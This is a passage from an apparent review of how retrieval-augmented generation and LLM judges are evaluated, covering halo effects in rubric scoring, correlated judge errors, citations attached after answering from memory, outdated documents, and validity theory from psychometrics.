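| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

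The row for conflicting facts is the best evidence of halo. In one example, a summary of a conversation about tablets said that Apple was the best brand, when the speaker had said the opposite. The sentence is grammatical, but changes of this kind lowered grammaticality scores by nearly three points. Spelling mistakes had a weaker effect on unrelated qualities.

The other rows look quite different. An invented continuation lowered non-hallucination, defined as the absence of information that the source doesn't mention, and barely changed grammaticality or coherence. But it lowered faithfulness by only 0.19, although the definition of faithfulness covered unsupported additions. The shop's claim about the manager is this type of addition, so a judge like GPT-3.5 might overlook it when asked for an overall faithfulness mark. Deleting a sentence barely changed any score, including informativeness.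 Halo does not explain these failures to notice a fault.

Forty annotators checked which qualities each change should affect. Given detailed definitions, they agreed with the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases on a small sample. However, the annotators saw the original and damaged texts side by side, so they could much more easily see exactly what had changed. GPT-3.5 saw one text at a time, and people working that way might also have let a glaring error affect their other scores.

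Hu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 on a fifth of the data. It was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged, especially when the text contained grammatical errors or contradictions. Both models date from November 2023. Telling the judge to consider only the named quality helped only slightly and inconsistently, and breaking the task into steps did not solve the problem either. The unwanted drops persisted even when the prompt contained no criterion, so Hu and colleagues concluded that the drops come from a default way of evaluating text.

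### Five criteria and one overall verdict

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied chat answers from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. The researchers converted the results to a scale from 1 to 5.

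They used a measure called schematic adherence to test whether the overall verdict followed from the five criteria. With o as the overall score and f₁ to f₅ as the criterion scores, they fitted

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

and calculated R², the share of the variance in o that the equation explains. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, and kept the higher R². The remainder is variance that the criteria leave unexplained.

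| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats this unexplained share as implicit bias, but it could equally be random error. In the runs without reasoning, the software failed to extract 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores and recorded ties instead, which may have weakened the relation further.

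Feuer and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the criteria to test whether they were distinct. Averaged over the four judges, most pairs correlated above 0.93, which the researchers called factor collapse. They also used the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between questions scored on different criteria by the typical correlation between questions scored on the same criterion. A ratio near 1 means the criteria are indistinguishable, and the usual limit is 0.85. Their third measure, the cross-loading ratio, is based on factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could account for the correlations. The ratio divides a criterion's link to its own factor by its strongest link to any other factor. A value of 1 means no separation and 2 means strong separation. Correctness, completeness and style showed only moderate separation on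 these measures, while conciseness did much better.

The scores therefore only partly collapsed into one factor. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found the same pattern in 12,000 earlier judgements by GPT-4o on this benchmark. Correctness, completeness and style each had a correlation, or loading, of 0.81 to 0.84 with one factor, which the researchers named Quality. Safety and conciseness had loadings of 0.10 and −0.10.

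A halo effect alone does not explain both of the main findings of Feuer and colleagues. If a single impression determined both the criterion scores and the overall verdict, the criterion scores would predict the verdict well. For GPT-4o-mini they mostly did, which is consistent with a strong common component. They hardly did for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so its overall verdicts depended mostly on something that its criterion scores did not capture.

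### Different judges with the same errors

Using a different judge for each metric corrects for one judge's habits only if the judges' errors are independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested for independence in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using seven human-labelled benchmarks that cover essays, chat replies, dialogues and long-form answers. They compared three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of permitted answers and writes no text. The LLM judges reason before answering and the decision models do not, so one might expect the two kinds of judge to make different mistakes.

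The LLM judges mostly made the same errors as Jev and the Decider. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For chat replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, agreement in the group with Jev was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

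The labels may be part of the reason. Jev and the LLM judges gave lower marks than people did on six of the seven graded sets, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria omitted. In that case, the judges would be applying the same criteria correctly, but their marks would be wrong according to the labels. However, the result held whether the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time, and when larger models replaced them. Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure how closely a judge's scores for different criteria matched. Their result implies that swapping judges may leave much of the common component in place.

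Judges from different companies seem somewhat more independent. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them, after the analysis removed differences in how they used the scale.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) scored systems that write research summaries from retrieved papers, and repeated its evaluation with GPT-4o, a Llama 4 model and a version of DeepSeek-R1 as judges. The judges' scores on a given metric often correlated above 0.9, and always above 0.41. This agreement could arise because the metrics are sound or because the judges make the same errors. The metrics also agreed with human annotations more than 70% of the time, which favours the first explanation but does not rule out shared errors.

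### The influence of the rubric's wording

The text of a criterion can affect scores regardless of the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and the classifiers did better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the judge than it may seem, because some criteria are easier to meet than others.

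In a more worrying follow-up test, the researchers reversed the meaning of each criterion and kept the medical answer fixed, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict. Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. When the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that broke it, the verdict changed in 38% of cases. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so some of the reversals may have been faulty. Even so, a judge that so often keeps its verdict when the criterion is reversed must be responding partly to something else, such as the general quality of the answer, though much larger judges may do better.

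*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examined whether judges follow the rubric or just associate certain numbers with good answers. This habit could affect every score, but it did not affect them equally. On SummEval, six of seven judges had their largest deficits on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest deficit on consistency.

A rubric that doesn't suit the data can also distort just one score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) scored SummEval's summaries, which are all in lower case, with a fluency rubric that penalises formatting problems. Agreement with experts on fluency (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. Agreement on the other three qualities ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

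### Human raters show halo too

Defenders of separate scores reply that people also let a general impression affect their marks, so it is unfair to hold judges to a higher standard. Sunkavalli tested this by fixing the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then having the twelve judges mark 977 Portuguese essays, each giving five marks in a single call. A statistical model predicted each mark from the essay's overall level, the judge's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. Sunkavalli then took the differences between actual and predicted marks and measured halo as their average correlation across criteria. A positive correlation meant that a judge who marked an essay above the prediction on one criterion tended to do so on the others.

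The judges averaged 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained people who had marked English essays. That narrowly met the threshold set in advance, but the judges and the people had marked different essays under different marking schemes. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges mark the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed.

| Halo on the same English essays | First essay set | Second essay set |
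|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, median and range | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) |
| Two trained human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On these figures, the judges showed no more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli still considers the question open, because the check came after the first result was known and the measure is unstable. The same human marks gave values of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges.

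The measure would also miss any halo that all the judges share, because the model estimates each essay's overall level from all of them together and would count a shared impression as part of the essay's quality. The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests often made the same mistakes, so the true amount of halo could be considerably higher.

The choice of human raters also matters. In SummEval, the experts distinguished between the four qualities, while the crowd workers rated them almost interchangeably. Haldar and colleagues found that the scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 resembled the experts' pattern more than the crowd's, although neither model grouped the qualities exactly as the experts did. GPT-3.5 had done worse against the same experts two years earlier. Newer models may therefore be better at distinguishing between criteria, but the prompts and scoring methods also differed.

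For further evidence, Haldar and colleagues identified features inside the two models that were active mainly for summaries experts had rated well on a particular quality, or mainly for those rated badly. When they repeated the selection for the same quality on different summaries, the overlap between the two sets of features was 0.86 for Gemma 3 and 0.83 for Qwen 3.5. The overlap between features for different qualities was only 0.62 and 0.40, which suggests that the models represent the qualities differently. But they selected the features using the experts' ratings of each quality, so some of the difference may come from the experts.

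### Good answers may be good in several ways

A common component need not be an error. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, the average correlation between a judge's raw marks for different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, and was 0.64 for the pooled human marks. After the model removed each essay's overall level, the judges' correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.49. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects something the raters agreed on, and the simplest explanation is that students who write well tend to do well on several criteria.

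The same explanation probably accounts for part of the factor collapse in chat answers. In their main setting, Feuer and colleagues compared models ranging from OPT-125m, a tiny 2022 model, to GPT-4. Any competent judge would find the GPT-4 answers more correct, more complete and better written. A fairer test would compare answers of similar overall quality that differ in one respect. Hu and colleagues' damaged texts come close to that, so differences in overall quality are less likely to explain their results for conflicting facts than to explain a correlation of 0.93.

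For a set of long-form answers to Reddit questions, one of Rao and Callison-Burch's baselines used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. It matched 68.1% of the human labels, and no judge did significantly better. Either the two groups of answers really differed on the criteria, or the people who labelled them formed general impressions of their own.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

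If part of the common component comes from the prompt, separate calls should reduce it. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 essays. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and exploratory, and about half of the halo remained.

Other results suggest that separate calls alone aren't enough. Hu and colleagues assessed one quality per prompt, and contradictions still lowered the scores for grammar. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria in isolation changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of models largely intact, which either a halo effect or real differences in ability could explain. In retrieval, *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) graded passages separately for exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, then combined the grades. The combined scores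 ranked search systems almost exactly as human judgements did (rank correlation 0.99). This supports the combined score but does not show that the four grades measured different things.

RAG metrics that check one claim at a time split the judging into smaller steps than any of these tests did, so the evidence of halo applies more directly to metrics that give one overall mark, as Ragas' newer scores do. The Khmer results described earlier are also evidence against halo, because scores based on a single impression would be unlikely to rank the most faithful model last for answer relevance.

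## The view that the metrics measure the wrong properties

Even if halo is small, separate scores may not measure the right properties. A faithfulness score could give the same result every time and correlate only weakly with relevance, yet still fail to capture part of what faithfulness means. Critics point to four such gaps: between support and use, contradiction and assertion, relevance and usefulness, and support and truth.

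### Support and use

A citation appears to show where a statement came from, but an attribution metric only checks whether the cited passage supports the statement. A model can pass this check by writing something from memory and then attaching a passage that happens to agree, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls post-rationalisation. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents states that it is Berlin. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites this document may have taken the answer from it, or may have produced the answer from memory and then found a match. The output is the same either way, so comparing the answer with the document cannot show which happened.

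Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. This is stricter than the sense of "faithful" in Ragas and similar libraries, so "use" is a clearer word for the extra condition.

If a model used the passage it cites, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the context should not move the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers, on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when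 the model had cited it for something else.

The higher figures need care because a high raw rate for passages the model had already cited can come from how those passages were chosen. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control that used the same context without the planted phrase. Passages that the model had already cited for another sentence were cited somewhere in the new answer in 79–90% of cases with the planted phrase and in 100% of cases without it. The control rate was 100% because the researchers had chosen these passages for being cited.

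The rate was 9–15% on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9% on one built from web text, counting only previously uncited passages and citations for the same claim. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary. But the altered passage does contain those words, so a model told to answer only from the passages may be following those instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but did not check by hand how often it applies.

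Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion as the planting tests. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations between the two runs to see which ones changed its tendency to cite. That tendency depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering, though single-fact questions may not be typical.

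### Tracing an answer to its source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to find the source of an answer by changing the facts in the context:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false number.
3. Ask the question again. A model that reports the false number used the context, and one that repeats the original number relied on memory.

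When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of them, but when they dated the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967. Abbas and colleagues discarded the 19–24% of cases in which the new answer contained neither the original number nor the altered one.

They ran six models on 800 factual questions from a dataset called ASQA:

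| Model | Share of claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the context. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing from a citation about whether a claim came from memory or from the context.

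The rates depend on how far the altered year is from the true one. The table reports rates for years moved by 18 to 40. When years moved by only two to five, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and when they moved by 120 to 200, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. It is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date, so the lowest rates are probably the fairest. Small mistakes in the procedure also affect the rates. An earlier version left passage titles unedited, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7%.

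Three annotators from outside the author team checked the automatic labels on the same 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. They saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not the label. Individually, they agreed with the labels in 77–82% of cases. Their majority verdict agreed in 82.8% (kappa 0.658, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Pairs of annotators agreed with each other in 75–81% of cases, so the annotators agreed with the labels about as often as they agreed with each other. Of the 20 answers where the majority disagreed with the label, the method traced 18 to the context while the annotators traced them to memory. In 15 of these, the model had repeated the false number while objecting to it. If the annotators are right, the method undercounts answers from memory. Nobody checked the labels for the other five models.

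Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment checkers could identify claims made from memory, and found them no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes. This is right for ordinary retrieval but doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the true number from every passage. A good checker should have noticed that a passage with the date 1866 does not support 1037. The experiment shows that the four small checkers missed conflicting numbers. The argument that support checking cannot detect whether a model used a passage is a logical one, since even a perfect checker has to pass a claim that the passage supports.

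A better signal came from comparing how likely the model was to write the number with and without the passages. But this mostly measures what the model already knows, which it may not use when it has the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

A customer who checks the 14-day rule on the shop's returns page will find it there, whether the model took it from the page or from memory. The difference matters to the developer, because an answer from memory won't change when the page does. If the shop extends the period to 21 days, the model may still give the period as 14, even though every test before the change gave perfect scores. The faithfulness score would fall, but by then customers would have received the wrong answer.

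### Contradiction and assertion

Judges that look for contradictions can also report faults that aren't there. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that the hallucination rate in teams of AI agents rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when each agent saw its teammates' messages, and concluded that one agent's error was spreading to the others. Rodrigues withdraws that conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

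In the experiments, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge then compared the agents' outputs with six true facts. A planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. A judge told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts would flag this sentence, even though the planner has caught the error.

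The original outputs no longer existed, so Rodrigues re-scored those of a later version from July 2026, in which GPT-4o-mini as judge had found a rise from 0.289 to 0.554. GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B labelled each fact in 1,832 outputs, recording whether the agent asserted a wrong value as its own or only attributed it to another source. For teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the majority labels gave these rates:

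| Wrong values | No messages shared | All messages shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Mentioned in either way | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

The small fall in asserted errors is not distinguishable from zero. In 49 of the 50 outputs that teammates wrote after seeing the booking agent's messages, the wrong destination appeared only as someone else's claim.

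Rodrigues sets out the problem as simple accounting. If M is the rate of mentions, A the rate of assertions and T the rate of attributed values, then M = A + T, and for the difference between two conditions

ΔM = ΔA + ΔT

A study of hallucination needs to measure ΔA, but the judge measures ΔM, so the comparison is wrong by ΔT. If the judge had miscounted reports equally often in both conditions, both rates would have been too high, but ΔT would have been zero and the comparison correct. Random errors unrelated to the condition would have made the estimate less precise, and more trials would have reduced that imprecision. Here, agents could report a teammate's mistake only after seeing it, and seeing it was the treatment, so the judge's error grew with the treatment. More trials would have made the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

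The size of the bias follows almost entirely from the design. A wrong destination affects two of the six facts, the city and its airport, and the booking agent's teammates wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored. If all of those outputs mentioned both errors and asserted neither, the measured rate would rise by 2/6 × 5/8 = 0.208, which is close to the actual contribution of 0.204.

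The corrected finding is less certain than the diagnosis. In 40 new trials per condition, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, sharing messages lowered asserted errors by 0.051 when both judges had to agree, but raised them by 0.016 when one was enough. Mentions rose under both rules. Human labels are still pending, and the agents were prompted to point out conflicts, which may have made such reports unusually common.

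The same bias could affect grounded answers whenever documents disagree. If the shop's context contained an old page, a helpful answer might state that buyers have 14 days and mention that the old page lists 30. A developer who tested a prompt encouraging such warnings could see the hallucination rate rise because the answers disclosed more of these conflicts.

A judge can also treat a claim as supported just because nothing contradicts it, as DeepEval's faithfulness metric does. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answers generated with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on that metric, while answers generated without any context scored 0.978.

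### Relevance and usefulness

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. Its example is the question "What country does Ali live in?" with the context "Ali lives in Paris". The context is relevant, and the original Ragas formula could score it 1/1, but it is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

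Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels of whether the context was sufficient to answer the question for 93% of 115 questions. Joren and colleagues then used it on Musique, a dataset of questions that require several facts and come with their own passages. The model rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, so even test sets that supply passages often leave out information needed to answer.

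When the context was insufficient, the larger models tested in 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Retrieval also made models more likely to answer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing between two options. Sufficiency describes the evidence better than relevance does, but it can't predict on its own whether an answer will be correct.

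Relevance scores also treat all unhelpful passages as equally harmless. Search engineers often use nDCG, which gives credit for each relevant passage, and more credit the higher it ranks. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models one passage that answered the question and four that did not. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the four were passages that easily mislead a model than when they were passages that rarely do, even though nDCG was the same in both cases.

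Their alternative, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), starts by giving the model one passage at a time. If p₀ is the probability that the model declines to answer, the passage's utility is

u = R × (1 − p₀)

where R is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. A passage without the answer is therefore worse the more it tempts the model to reply. For k passages,

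UDCG = σ( (1/k) × Σuᵢ⁺ + (γ/k) × Σuᵢ⁻ )

Here uᵢ⁺ stands for the positive utilities and uᵢ⁻ for the negative ones. The weight γ is 1/3 in the main tests, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the shop's customer asks only how long a buyer has to return opened software. With invented utilities, the 14-day rule might get 0.95. The 30-day rule for unopened goods looks relevant but gives the wrong answer, so it might get −0.80, and the other three sentences might add up to −0.15. Then UDCG = σ(0.95/5 − 0.95/15) = σ(0.127) = 0.53. Replacing the 30-day rule with a harmless shipping sentence at −0.05 raises the score to 0.54. The two scores are close because, with this γ, UDCG can only range from 0.42 to 0.73. It is therefore more useful for ranking contexts than for judging one alone.

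To validate the metric, Trappolini and colleagues gave each model ten different contexts per question. They ranked the contexts by outcome, with correct answers first, refusals next and wrong answers last. They then calculated the rank correlation between this ordering and each metric. The correlations below are averages over five question sets. Precision is the share of passages that are relevant.

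| Model | nDCG | Precision | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Llama 70B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

UDCG is consistently better, though the study's design helps it. An answer counted as correct only if the context contained a passage that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled relevant, which ties every metric in the table to the outcome. UDCG also measures how readily each model declines to answer, and the outcome ranking places declining above a wrong answer. The metric needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Still, the comparison of easy and hard distractors doesn't depend on any of this, and it shows that equally relevant contexts can differ in usefulness.

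### Support and truth

A faithfulness check should catch a model that applies the 30-day rule for unopened goods to opened software, because the rule does not support that answer. But if the source itself is false, an answer that repeats it can still pass. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) treats irrelevant and false evidence as separate failures and finds false evidence harder to resist. Its own system adopted the false answer on 25% of questions, compared with 35–41% for the other systems tested.

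Most false sources in a company's files were probably true once. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with dated official sources. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end judicial deference to federal agencies. They found the questions that a model could answer correctly without documents, then asked them again with an outdated document. With a neutral prompt, the outdated document overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama and 37% from Qwen. Instructions to follow the document raised the figures to 66% and 75%. For GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. An automatic judge classified the written answers and agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

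Ahmed and colleagues did not compute faithfulness or relevance, but the definitions determine how sound metrics would score these answers. The outdated document and the answer based on it both address the question, and the document supports the answer, so every score would be high. If a model ignored the document and gave the correct answer from memory, its faithfulness score would be low, so the metric would rank the correct answer below the wrong one.

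Retrieval scores don't capture whether information comes from the right time either. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which promotes a system for retiring old facts, reports that the old and new values of a changed fact have almost identical embedding similarity to the query. *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time, calls nDCG "temporally blind". In its example, a system asked about Bitcoin from 2017 to 2024 could retrieve documents from 2015 and still score highly.

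Adding dates to the documents may not be enough. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same document at two evaluation dates, one before and one after the rule in it lapsed. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt stated when the rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. An LLM judge would probably also need to be told when a rule stopped applying to notice that the source had expired.

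### Faults that no score reveals

Some of these faults would lower at least one score if the metrics worked perfectly. Others would lower none.

| Fault | Faithfulness | Context relevance | Answer relevance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory and cites a passage that agrees | High | High | High | High |
| The passages are relevant but insufficient, and the model invents the rest | Low | Can be high | High | Low |
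| A distracting passage leads the model to an unsupported answer | Low | Can be high | High | Low |
| The source is false or outdated, and the model follows it | High | High | High | High |

No score responds to the faults in the first and last rows, so a team could add more metrics of the same kind, or use a different judge for each metric, and still miss them. Correlations between the scores would not reveal these faults either.

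A high faithfulness score is not evidence that the model used the documents, because an answer from memory can be detected only when the documents don't support it. Michaels and Johnson suspected GPT-5.5 of giving such unsupported answers from memory. Its answers had the highest relevance in their comparison, at 0.756.

Finding either hidden fault takes information that the scores do not use. To test whether the model uses the context, a developer can change a fact in it and ask the question again. To test whether the answer is true, the developer has to compare it with a newer or independent source. A correctness score makes this comparison if somebody keeps the reference answers up to date.

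### The defence of narrow metrics

Defenders of the metrics reply that these are complaints about the metrics' names. A spelling checker that accepts "Paris is the capital of Italy" is working properly, because it is meant to check only spelling. Similarly, faithfulness means support from the context, so a score can measure it without checking whether the context is true. TruLens's developers state this limit in their own claim about hallucination.

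The Rodrigues case fits this defence well. The mistake was calling the judge's score a hallucination rate. If it had been called "mentions of wrong values", the score would have been roughly right, and the rise of 0.200 would have been a real finding about what agents discuss.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied Ragas faithfulness, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, to 20 answers to questions that the documents only partly covered. All 20 scored below 1, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims, so the metric was useless for detecting invented claims in this set. It had rejected advice, arithmetic on figures in the documents, and the phrase "I don't have that information". It worked better as a measure of how strictly an answer keeps to the documents, since rejecting advice is then reasonable. Even by that standard, though, it was wrong to reject correct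 arithmetic, because anyone who accepts the figures must accept their sum.

The defence also requires that each score be used only for what its name describes, which makes validity a property of a particular use of a score, not of the score in general. Developers rarely use the scores so narrowly. They take context relevance as a sign that the retriever supplies what the model needs, but accuracy can fall by nine points while relevance stays the same. They also treat high faithfulness as sufficient grounds for releasing a system. If a shop changed its returns policy yesterday, its retrieved pages could support 100% of its answers today, and somebody would still have to check that the pages were current.

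## The view that agreement with people is the test that matters

Some researchers and developers hold that a score is good enough if it predicts what a person reading the answers would decide. Suppose the shop's returns clerk reads 500 answers and approves 420 of them, and an automatic score picks out almost the same 420. On this view, the shop can use the score in place of the clerk, even if the score partly reflects spelling or correlates at 0.9 with answer relevance. Doctors likewise use blood tests that predict a disease before anyone knows why the tests work.

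With this approach, nobody has to settle what faithfulness means before testing a score against the clerk's decisions, and the same test works for an LLM judge, an entailment checker or a count of shared words. Halo is also no longer a fault in itself. If the clerk marks down clumsy answers, a judge that does the same will predict the clerk better than one that doesn't. If the clerk doesn't, the judge's habit will lower the agreement, provided the sample includes answers that are clumsy but faithful.

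Psychologists call this criterion validity, which *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) defines as how well test results correspond to external standards. The idea is older than construct validity. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, early researchers treated validity as a fixed property that a single statistic could capture, usually the correlation between test scores and a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl reserved construct validation for qualities that no criterion fully defines. Defenders of human agreement can reply that automatic metrics do have such a criterion, because they exist to replace human judgement.

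### Validity for a particular use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), the psychologist Samuel Messick rejected the division of validity into separate types as fragmented and incomplete, partly because it ignored the social consequences of using scores. As *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) explains, Messick treated the old types as different kinds of evidence for construct validity. Agreement with a criterion is therefore one part of the case for a score. Messick also held that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores and the actions they base on them, not to the test itself.

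Michael Kane developed this into a method, which *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) summarises. The method requires anyone who relies on a score to state the inferences and assumptions behind it, and evidence for an interpretation does not automatically justify using the score for consequential decisions. The shop might interpret a score of 0.90 as meaning that the context supports 90% of the claims in its test answers. Releasing the system on that basis also assumes that customers will ask similar questions and that one unsupported claim in ten is tolerable.

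The same paper separates agreement on the level of scores from agreement on their order. If a judge rates every version of the shop's system 0.10 higher than the clerk does, it will still rank the versions in the same order. But a rule that releases any version scoring above 0.90 would release one that the clerk scores at 0.81. The judge's scores are therefore valid for choosing between versions but not for applying the threshold.

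Messick and Kane therefore only partly support the case for human agreement. They would accept a score for a narrow use on narrow evidence, but would require a separate argument for each new use. Critics think even this is too permissive. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that focusing on inferences from scores leaves the account of what a test measures underdeveloped. The main alternative is Denny Borsboom's causal theory. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes it, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score.

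The causal test matters even to a developer who cares only about prediction. Suppose a judge agrees with the clerk because it marks down spelling mistakes, and the shop's current model makes them whenever it invents claims. That agreement will disappear when the shop switches to a model that invents claims without spelling mistakes.

### Whose judgement counts

*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to search engines and RAG systems. Actual effectiveness is how well a system achieves its real aim, such as helping the people who use it. Apparent effectiveness is the score an evaluation gives it. An evaluation is valid to the extent that the two agree. Most research tries to raise apparent effectiveness and assumes the two agree, which can lead to false conclusions. In the early web search tests at TREC, a long-running series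 of retrieval evaluations, several teams found that hyperlink data was at best no help. Hyperlinks are extremely useful in web search, but the tests did not represent how people used the web.

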